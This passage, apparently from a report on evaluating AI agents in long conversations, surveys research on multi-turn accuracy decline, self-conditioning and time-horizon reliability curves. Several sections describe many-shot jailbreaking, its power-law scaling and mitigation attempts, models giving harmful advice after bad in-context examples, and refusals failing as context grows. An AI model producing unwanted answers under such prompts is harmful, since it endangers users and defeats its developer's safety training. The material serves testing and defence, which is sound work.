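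The 36-point gap in the table's first row probably overstates the difficulty of conversation itself. On database queries, five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 split tasks, although all five had solved more than 90% of them from a single message. Some feature of the test may have capped their scores, since such different models are unlikely to share a limit so exactly. On code, some models lost much less. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 93%, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 97% to 88%, although two clarifying questions that changed nothing about the task lowered Sonnet's score to 58%.

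### Planting mistakes in a model's history

In these conversations, the model had to work out what the user wanted. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, instead gave the model both the plan and the necessary knowledge, so that it only had to carry out the plan. Their prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

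They tested open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model that was 99% accurate at every step would have made no mistakes in 86% of runs by that point.

One error in a running total makes every later total wrong, so Sinha and colleagues also graded each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure also fell as the run went on.

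The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its initial level even after a flawless history, so length had some effect by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted mistakes rose. They call this tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its history contains its own earlier ones *self-conditioning*. They suggest it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a long list of wrong sums makes another wrong sum likely. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history, but they too got worse as the planted mistakes increased.

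Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. In models without thinking, deleting the history reduced the effect, and telling the models to check their work did not fully remove it.

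A model can ignore its earlier totals in this task because the user's messages contain every word it needs to recompute the sum. The refund assistant can redo its arithmetic too, but it can't disregard a payment it has already made. The split-instruction experiments also give reason to doubt that thinking would solve the whole problem. The two thinking models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were also about a third longer, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tended to contain more unfounded assumptions.

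Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in one reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in every 10,000 additions. But it received all the words in one message, so the result doesn't show that it could keep a correct total through 2,176 separate turns.

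### Repeating one operation many times

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) varied the length of a task more directly. They asked five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to repeat a simple operation in a single reply. The tasks were replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of operators from quantum mechanics.

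With a constant and independent error rate, the chance of a perfect answer would shrink exponentially with length. In all 19 combinations of model and task, it instead stayed high for a while and then collapsed, at lengths between 7 and 344 operations. Hou and colleagues describe the chance of a perfect answer of *N* operations with this formula:

P(perfect) = exp(−β₀ × *N* × α^(*N*−1))

Here β₀ is the error rate for very short tasks, and each added operation multiplies the error rate by α. If β₀ is 0.1% and α is 1.05, the chance of a perfect answer is 98% for 10 operations, 92% for 25, 58% for 50 and practically zero for 100. A tester who stopped at 25 operations would have had little warning of this drop. With a constant error rate of 0.1%, the chance of a perfect answer would still be 90% for 100 operations.

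Other formulas that produce a similar collapse fit the data about as well. Hou and colleagues infer that errors at different positions affect one another, but the same curve would appear if errors were independent and every operation became harder in a longer string. Their results do rule out a constant error rate across all lengths.

Some tasks show no collapse at comparable lengths. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), sixteen open models followed chains of if–then rules about random symbols. Most stayed at or near perfect accuracy up to 64 steps, and accuracy fell at 128 steps only for some of the reasoning models. But the published margin of error implies about 20 trials at 128 steps, so a model with a perfect score could still have a failure rate above 10%.

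Steps within one task can also fail in different ways. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a 400-step bookkeeping task for Qwen3-8B, a small model, with thinking turned off. At each step the model had to tell whether it had seen a record before, process the record and add one to a counter. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never got the counter wrong. Its error rate for recognising repeated records rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

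When the experimenters inserted a block of irrelevant text before every step, the result for the counter reversed, and it failed in all 20 runs. The model took the counter's value from its own previous answers, so a wrong value persisted. When the experimenters stated the correct value before each message, the model returned to it within one or two steps. This is another reason for the shop to keep the refund total in its database.

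### What a clean history can conceal

Hand-written histories usually contain correct replies, so where self-conditioning occurs, an assistant will pass more often with them than with its own histories. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two by having nine models play the controller in radio dialogues, with a history that contained either their own earlier replies or the real human controller's.

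With short prompts, it made no visible difference whether models worked from their own history or the human controller's. With one long, over-detailed prompt, the replies of models working from their own history drifted away from the controller's within ten turns and never came back. With the human history, they stayed equally close for all 36 turns. One model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff to another facility. It handled the handoff correctly after the experimenters restored the human history, so a step-level test built from human transcripts would have passed the model.

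Averaged over all the prompts, the human history did not significantly increase one measure of similarity to the controller's words and slightly increased another. Similar wording is also only a rough sign that an instruction to a pilot is correct. Still, the comparison suggests that changing the prompt can make a harmless difference between histories serious, so a tester who has found no gap should check again after rewriting the prompt.

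A tester also cannot estimate a model's score after earlier errors by subtracting a fixed amount from its score without them. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares models' accuracy on spatial-reasoning problems with and without wrong answers in the earlier turns.

Each model attempted every problem 50 times. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a problem after a clean history and its accuracy after a bad one was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, too weak to distinguish from zero, and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Success on a problem after a clean history therefore doesn't reliably predict success on it after a bad one.

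The ranking of models can also change. *UserSWE* (2026) follows coding agents through conversations of up to eight turns. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks within the first turn. Among the four leading agents, GPT-6-Astra was last through the third turn and first by the eighth, although the four finished within six points of one another.

A history written by someone else can also make an assistant look worse than it is. When Li and colleagues removed the models' own replies from coding conversations, scores fell. A tester can measure whether a scripted history raises or lowers scores, and by how much, by grading the same next step after that history and after one from the assistant's own runs.

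### Simulated users, artificial tasks and older models

The users in the split-instruction experiments never objected to a wrong guess. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that most of the performance loss comes from this passivity and the resulting mismatch between what users mean and what models infer. Rewriting the user's input before the model received it recovered much of the loss. A real customer who sees the assistant refunding the wrong kettle would probably speak up. But Laban and colleagues point out that their simulated users always supplied all the information in the end and never wandered off the subject the way real customers do. Simulations alone can't show which difference matters more.

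Replaying a conversation with edited replies has a similar weakness, because the user's messages stay the same even where a real user would have responded differently. The running-sum task is even less like customer service, since it has one right answer at each turn and correcting a mistake doesn't raise its main score. Sinha and colleagues describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, though they also report self-conditioning in three more realistic agent tests, including a simulated web shop.

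Newer agents may avoid some long histories by doing several steps at once. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), two recent models completed ten listed steps in every run despite a tight cap on turns. The experimenters had to encrypt each step with the answer to the previous one to force the agents to work one step at a time.

Most of the models in the 2025 experiments now have successors, which seem to lose less. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o lost 19 points when the instructions were split, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on whole instructions but lost 16 points, so the best model in a single-message test did not have the smallest loss in conversation.

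## Experiments that change the length and content of the context

*Context length* is the number of tokens a model receives at a step. It grows during a run, so a test with short histories gives no direct evidence about late steps in a long run. Researchers have studied those steps by lengthening the context and varying the text they add.

### Unwanted answers and the number of examples

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured what models do when the context contains many examples of bad behaviour. A *shot* is one example in the context, and a *jailbreak* gets a model to give answers that its developer trained it to refuse. The examples showed an assistant giving such answers, and the team recorded how often the model did the same with a new question. The method never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. On yes/no questions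 about personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to change the behaviour of all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

The shape of the increase matters more for testing. Counting unwanted answers reveals little when there are almost none, so Anil and colleagues also recorded the probability that the model gave to a particular unwanted answer, which a tester can measure even when the answer is too rare to appear in a sample. On average it followed this formula:

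−log P(unwanted answer) = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*

The left side measures how improbable the answer is, and is zero when the answer is certain. *n* is the number of examples, and *C* sets how improbable the answer is when *n* is small. The exponent α sets how quickly the improbability falls as *n* grows, and *K* is the level it approaches with unlimited examples. This is a power law, and if *K* is zero, its graph is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

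Models also follow this law on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions, where examples in the context help them answer correctly. This ability to pick up a pattern from the input without further training is called *in-context learning*. Anil and colleagues suspect that the same mechanism produces the unwanted answers. If so, developers may find it hard to prevent those answers without damaging in-context learning. A model's own earlier mistakes can also set a pattern, even without an attacker.

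### Predicting long contexts from short ones

Suppose that *C* is 32, α is 0.5 and *K* is zero, and that each test question has one unwanted answer, which is equally likely for every question. The left side of the formula is then 16 with four examples, and it halves each time the number of examples quadruples. With 16 examples it is 8, which means a probability of about one in 3,000, so a tester who collected 1,000 answers would probably see no unwanted ones. With 256 examples it is 2, and about 135 of 1,000 answers would be unwanted. A tester could have predicted this from the probabilities measured at 4, 8 and 16 examples, without running any long tests.

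But the prediction depends on the formula. The second curve in this table has a *C* of 36, an α of 0.79 and a *K* of 4.

| Examples in the context | Chance of the unwanted answer, *K* = 0 | Chance of the unwanted answer, *K* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |
| 8 | 0.001% | 0.002% |
| 16 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 64 | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 13.5% | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 37% | 1.6% |

The two curves agree at 4 and 16 examples, and ordinary measurement error could hide the small difference at 8. At 256 examples, one curve's rate is more than ten times the other's. Tests with short contexts provide very little information about *K*, which determines how bad results can get in the longest contexts.

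Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested this kind of prediction on small models that they had trained on artificial data. They fitted four formulas to the first 5% of each curve and used them to predict the rest. The best formula, which treats the model as inferring which of several known tasks the examples come from, had an error of 4.9% of the average probability. The power law had an error of 6.2%, and a version of it with one more parameter had an error of 11.4%. When fitted to whole curves, all four formulas had errors of just under 3%, so a good fit to the available data did not show which formula would predict best.

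The four formulas also fitted curves from seven real models, with average errors of about 16%, and most of the differences between the formulas were too small to be reliable. Arora and colleagues left out the last tenth of each model's context window (the most text it can accept) because many models got worse there, so the results don't cover the lengths that a tester worried about very long runs would want to know about.

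Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found the same general pattern in small open models. As examples were added, the chance of the unwanted answer stayed low at first, rose steeply and then levelled off. Their predictions of how many examples it would take to make that answer the more likely one correlated at 0.97 with the observed numbers. But these predictions were for new strengths of a second intervention, which changed the model's internal activity directly. The fitted data already included long contexts at other strengths, so the result doesn't show that short contexts alone would have been enough to make the predictions.

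### Whether further training flattens the curve

Anil and colleagues measured how the power law changed after two kinds of further training, one in which the model imitates good answers and one in which it is rewarded for them. Both made unwanted answers less likely when the context contained no examples, but left the exponent about the same. In the numerical example, training that doubled *C* to 64 would raise the number of examples needed to reach a rate of 13.5% from 256 to 1,024. The improvement would be large in a short test, but the problem would return in a longer one. Training on the attack itself, with up to ten examples in the context, had the same effect when they tested with up to 30 examples.

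Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. After they trained it on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks followed by proper refusals, the slope became much flatter on four sets of test questions and disappeared on some of them. The model gave almost no unwanted answers, even with 48 examples in the context.

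These results may be compatible. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 65 examples and tested nothing longer, whereas Anil and colleagues tested at up to three times their training length. On one set of questions, where some slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that unwanted answers would return at about 256 examples. That would take about 32,000 tokens, four times what their set-up allowed.

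The number of examples may not be the right measure of length for every model. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) used contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They found that total length mattered more than the number or content of the examples, and that the rate of unwanted answers did not rise steadily.

### Examples that change answers on unrelated subjects

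In these experiments, the final question usually resembled the examples. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2026 that a few bad examples on one subject can also change a model's answers on others. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined when this happens. Gemini 3.1 Pro was given eight examples of reckless financial advice and then asked 35 questions unrelated to money or danger. About 29% of its answers were seriously misguided. For example, it advised someone who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all friends and family at home. When the same financial advice appeared as documents for the model to consult, about 1% of its answers were seriously misguided.

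An agent's context contains both its own earlier replies and the results of its tool calls, so the team also tested bad advice in each of these places. The advice alone led to misguided answers no more than 5% of the time. When the user also asked the model to continue in the same manner, Gemini's rate rose to about 45–52% with the advice in either place. Grok 4.1's rate reached 35% when bad financial advice was in its own replies, but only 1% when the same advice was in tool results. A tester who checked only tool results would have missed this effect in Grok.

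GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave no misguided answers in a smaller test. The test had only 32 answers per condition, so it could have missed a rate of a few per cent.

Gemini gave misguided answers 40.6% of the time after two examples of bad financial advice and 7.8% of the time after 64, as it refused more often. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested only one set of examples and caution that the particular examples or the length of the prompt could explain the decline. Even so, a tester who expected the many-shot pattern, in which more examples make answers worse, would have predicted the wrong direction.

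Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute, ran a similar test on four smaller models, with 18 answers per condition. Four examples of reckless financial advice had almost no effect by themselves. When an instruction to follow the pattern of the examples was added, the rate of harmful answers rose to between 67% and 83% for three models and to 11% for Claude 3 Haiku. Claude mostly treated the examples as its own past mistakes and refused to give advice, even on harmless subjects. At the shop, an instruction to "stay consistent with earlier replies" might likewise cause harm when earlier replies were bad, but a test whose earlier replies were all good would not reveal the problem.

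### Agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Most text in a long run does not give the model examples to follow. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) studied how such text affects agents in *When Refusals Fail*. They used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tool-use tasks with harmless counterparts, and chose the easiest versions, which all the models could solve without extra text. They then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description. The padding was random tokens, unrelated fiction, Wikipedia articles on the subject of the task, or descriptions of other tasks.

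With random tokens after the task, the four models behaved very differently:

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fell from about 80%, to either 10% or 40% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | fell slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | fell by 10 percentage points |
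| GPT-5 | stayed very high | stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest length tested |

The paper's abstract gives Grok's refusal rate as about 10% with 200,000 tokens, but according to the results section the rate halved, which would make it about 40%. It fell substantially in either case.

Grok's fall in refusals is weak evidence that it became more dangerous, because at that length it could not complete even the harmless tasks, and its performance on the harmful ones had also collapsed. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals are similarly weak evidence of safety. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, although its performance kept getting worse. A few refusals also came only after an agent had begun the task, when it might already have done some harm.

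Refusals and completed harmful tasks can both decrease. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares GPT-6-Luna alone with DrugAgent, a research agent built on a language model. On direct harmful requests, explicit refusals fell from 46.0% with the model alone to 8.7% with DrugAgent, and successful harmful answers fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. A tester therefore needs to record refusals, completed harmful tasks and performance on harmless tasks separately.

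The kind of padding also affected performance. GPT-4.1-nano did best with fiction and worst with descriptions of other tasks. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, performance fell more slowly when the padding came before the task. A refund assistant normally has this easier arrangement, with old messages before the latest request, but a long tool result can also separate the request from the next step.

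Other studies of refusals have found more consistent declines in safety. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that models were substantially less safe in longer contexts when they had to piece together a harmful purpose from scattered fragments. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which covers models that work with images as well as text, finds that models fail to refuse more often as the number of tool calls rises. It suggests that this happens because tool results dilute the original request.

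The content of the context can affect a model's behavior even before a run begins. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), the same model refused 58% of harmful requests in a chatbot format and 3% when its input also described its role as an agent and the tools it could use. Refusal rates from a chatbot test would be a very poor guide to how often the refund assistant refuses, even if every conversation were one message long.

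### Separating the effect of length from the effect of content

Adding text changes both the length of the context and its content. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate length by inserting irrelevant text between a problem and the final question. With about 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still copy out 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Performance also fell in many tests when the added text was only blank spaces, but not in all of them. Adding 30,000 blank spaces lowered GPT-4o's score on school maths by 7 points and raised Gemini's by about 6.

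Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that the content of the context matters far more than its length when a model has to find a fact. Five small open models had to recall a four-digit code from somewhere in the context. One was still right at least 96% of the time with 32,000 tokens of neutral text. When statements in the same form as the fact replaced the neutral text, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same item.

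Liu also disputes one of Du and colleagues' main pieces of evidence, a test in which they hid the added text from the model but kept its place in the sequence. In Liu's recall task, hiding 32,000 tokens this way lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it at all, so the hiding itself was probably harmful. But Liu found that blank spaces can also do harm. Filling out 4,096 tokens of context with them reduced one model's exam score from 59% to 36%. Added length seems to do little harm when a model only has to look something up but can lower accuracy when it has to reason, at least in models this small.

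Safety filters also lose accuracy in long texts, mainly because harmless material dilutes the harmful part. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that filters caught 76% of unsafe texts at 250 tokens but only 25% when harmless text extended the input to 32,000 tokens. When repeats of the unsafe passage extended the input instead, the share caught fell only from 85% to 68%.

At the shop, a customer who chats at length about the weather may therefore cause fewer errors than one with two orders for the same kettle, because the agent can confuse the two order numbers even in a short conversation. A test that varied only the number of tokens would not detect this difference.

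### Choosing lengths and contents to test

Testing at several context lengths supports claims only about those lengths and the kind of text used to fill them. Estimates for the lengths in between can be wrong if the gaps are wide. Grok 4 Fast's performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, so a tester who stopped at 50,000 would have missed the collapse, and one who tested only at 10,000 and 200,000 would not have known where it began. A tester also can't assume that the failure rate will keep moving in the same direction beyond the longest length tested, or that longer contexts will be worse at all.

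Capping the context at the longest tested length removes the need to forecast results for longer contexts, just as a cap on run length does for longer runs. The tester can fill the test contexts with histories saved from the assistant's own runs, but should add cases with similar orders, conflicting dates and bad earlier replies. If a program starts a fresh context when a conversation reaches the cap, the tester must also test that handover.

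## What success rates at different task lengths reveal about failure within a run

Long runs are expensive to test, so testers would like to measure how often an agent succeeds on short tasks, see how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and extend the curve to untested lengths. A forecast that assumes a constant failure rate will underestimate success on long runs if agents fail less often the further they get, and overestimate it if they fail more often. Since 2025, researchers have argued about which happens, mostly using the same data from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California.

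### METR's curve and the half-life model

METR gives AI agents 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long a skilled person needs for it. For each agent, it fits a smooth curve to the success rates at different lengths. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's *time horizon*. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out, because agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The curve, known as log-logistic, has this formula:

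P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR scores only the finished work, so its data show whether a run failed but not when.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with one parameter. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that the task would take a human, no matter how far it has got. This is the multiplication rule with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. The longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated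 these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

Jacob Hilton offered a different explanation in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task is more likely to contain a very hard subtask, which may be enough to make an agent fail. In his model, a task of length *n* gets *n* random numbers and an agent of ability *m* gets *m* numbers. The agent succeeds if its highest number is higher than the task's. Each number is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is *m* / (*m* + *n*). This is METR's curve with β equal to 1. When Hilton fitted the curve to 14 AI models, β was between 0.71 and 1.13, and he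 suggested that errors in the human times could explain why most values were slightly below 1.

If Hilton is right, the shop's tester should look for the hardest steps, such as handling a customer with two orders for the same kettle, because an assistant that can handle those will usually get through a long conversation. If failures instead come from many small risks, passing the hardest steps is weaker evidence that it will. Hilton thought that the half-life model leaves out recovery from small errors and that his own leaves out failures on easier subtasks. Ord replied that he saw a constant failure rate as a first approximation and expected a better model to replace it.

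### Curves with a falling failure rate

Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's Paradox and the Future of AI Agents*, tried a Weibull curve, a standard choice in studies of how long machines or patients survive:

P(success) = exp(−(*t* / *c*)^κ)

The scale *c* sets the length of task an agent can usually complete, and the shape κ sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when κ is 1, as in the half-life model, rises when κ is above 1, and falls when κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, with values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This would mean that an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each later minute.

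In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard rate because of this result, chiefly because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. With a declining rate, agents would do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

Hamilton's curve fitted the data about as well as METR's did, with seven models favouring each. Take an agent with a horizon of one hour, a κ of 0.6 for the Weibull curve and a β of 1 for the log-logistic one:

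| Human time for the task | Success, half-life model | Success, Weibull curve | Success, log-logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.9% | 94% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves stay within about six percentage points of each other between 15 minutes and eight hours, so they are hard to tell apart with only a few hundred tasks. Both imply that the failure rate per unit of time falls as tasks get longer.

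### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling rate

These curves compare different tasks, and METR doesn't observe what happens when a 15-minute task goes on for four hours. Hamilton acknowledged that length and difficulty are nearly inseparable in the data, and Ord had warned in a 2025 footnote that mixing easier and harder tasks could make a constant failure rate look like a falling one.

Suppose that half of an agent's tasks carry a 1% chance of failure at every step and the other half carry a 20% chance, and that neither rate ever changes. The average failure rate at the first step is 10.5%. Runs on the hard tasks soon fail, so most of the runs that continue are on easy tasks, and the average rate among them drops:

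| Steps completed | Share of surviving runs on hard tasks | Average failure rate at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 26% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 11% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 1% | 1.3% |

Overall, 41% of 20-step runs succeed, but only about 1% of those on hard tasks do. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works, and at the shop this mistake would affect the customers with hard problems.

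The same mixture can make mistakes seem to cause further mistakes. If runs in this example continued after an error, the next step would go wrong 19% of the time after an error and 9% of the time after a correct step, even though errors have no effect on later steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder bugs may account for part of that gap. Comparing repeated runs of the same task removes much of this problem. In one such comparison, a tool call was still 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the expected sequence if the previous call had done so.

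Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that any log-logistic curve with a β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, if those rates vary in the right way from task to task. Tasks whose failure rates all rise could produce the same curve. Zhao also simulated tasks with constant rates and fitted a single Weibull curve to the pooled results. The fitted shape was 0.53, even lower than the typical value of 0.6 that Ord had taken as a sign of falling rates. Under Zhao's model, a fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within each task is at least 0.6, so the failure rate within a task could be falling, constant or rising.

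Real tasks do differ this much. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would all give the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the agent and the task's length.

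### What repeated runs of the same task add

Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced *pass^k*, a measure of consistency, with *τ-bench*. It is the probability that *k* separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, a tester calculates, for each task, the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. If the refund assistant handles a broken kettle correctly in 8 of 10 runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimated pass^2 for that task is about 62%.

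In the mixed-tasks example, 51% of ten-step runs succeed. If all tasks were alike, two runs of the same task would both succeed 26% of the time (51% squared). In the example, both succeed 41% of the time, because a task that succeeds once is probably an easy one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) recommends using the gap between these two figures as a quick check for hidden differences between tasks, or for conditions that runs share, such as the same prompt template or cached data.

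The gap is large in recent tests. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 69% of single runs and had a pass^8 of 44%. If all the tasks had been equally difficult for it, its pass^8 would have been 5%. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both succeeded in 29% of single runs, yet GLM's pass^8 was 16% and Kimi's was practically zero. GLM was dependable on some tasks, so a company could try to identify them and give the rest to people, but Kimi had no such group. Rankings can also change. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, GPT-6 Astra came fifth for single-run success but second for estimated pass^20.

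Zhao showed that repeated runs also provide information about what happens within a task. Suppose that tasks differ in difficulty, that the chance of completing each one follows a Weibull curve with the same shape *a*, and that repeated runs of a task are independent. Then:

pass^2 at length *t* = single-run success at length 2^(1/*a*) × *t*

If the failure rate is constant, *a* is 1, and the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a task twice as long succeeds. The mixed-tasks example fits this pattern, since two ten-step runs both succeed 41% of the time and a single 20-step run also succeeds 41% of the time.

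If the failure rate rises during a task, two fresh runs are more likely to both succeed than one run of twice the length is to succeed. A single run with the same chance of success as the pair must therefore be less than twice as long as each of them. With an *a* of 2, for example, it is only 1.4 times as long. If the failure rate falls, the matching run is more than twice as long, and with an *a* of 0.5 it is four times as long. The exponent 1/*a* is the number of doublings of length between the two curves, so a value below one indicates a rising failure rate and a value above one indicates a falling rate. Zhao also proved that this test for a rising or falling failure rate doesn't depend on the Weibull form.

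### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval for 1/*a* lay entirely above one. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling rate, which is weaker than evidence that the rate does not fall.

TH1.0 includes five leading models, which Zhao defined as those with a horizon of at least 100 minutes. For all five, the interval lay entirely below one, which points to a rising failure rate. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. GPT-5 therefore succeeded in both of two runs of a task about as often as in a single run of a task only 1.2 times as long.

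These figures come from pairs of runs that METR launched at different times. Runs launched together may fail together because of a shared fault unrelated to the task, such as a server problem. Those shared failures would make 1/*a* look too small and wrongly suggest a rising rate.

The evidence from TH1.1 is weaker. Only five of its ten leading models had enough runs launched at different times, and three of those had intervals entirely below one. METR timed people on some tasks and relied on estimates for others. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten models had an interval entirely below one, even with all pairs of runs included. In TH1.0, three of the five models still did.

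The results also assume that runs launched at different times don't share a cause of failure, that the spread of difficulty is the same for short tasks as for long ones, and that overall success follows the log-logistic curve. The data can't confirm these assumptions, and Nguyen and Fithian's work gives a reason to doubt the last one. They found that difficulty for AI barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and increases steadily outside that range. A curve with this flat stretch predicted results on unseen tasks better than the log-logistic one.

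The most important assumption is that a long task behaves like a short one continued, so that the first hour of a task that takes a person four hours is like a one-hour task. Without this assumption, Zhao's result could simply mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time. At the shop, a twelve-step conversation is more likely to be a dispute than a simple refund with eight extra steps, and it may be harder from the first message.

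METR's choice of tasks makes the assumption more doubtful. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. A rising failure rate would fit the experiments on repeated operations and planted mistakes, but METR's data can't show whether agents fail because they have been working for a long time or because long tasks are harder throughout.

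### Forecasts at 99% reliability

The shape of the curve matters most to someone who needs high reliability. For the table's agent with a one-hour horizon, the log-logistic curve gives 99% success on tasks of up to 36 seconds, but the Weibull curve gives it only up to 3 seconds. Ord reports that when both curves are fitted to METR's data, their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20, and that the data don't show which curve is right.

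If the log-logistic curve gave the refund assistant a 99% horizon of ten minutes, and the Weibull curve gave one 20 times shorter, the Weibull horizon would be 30 seconds. A refund that takes a human colleague three minutes would be well over the Weibull horizon but under the log-logistic one.

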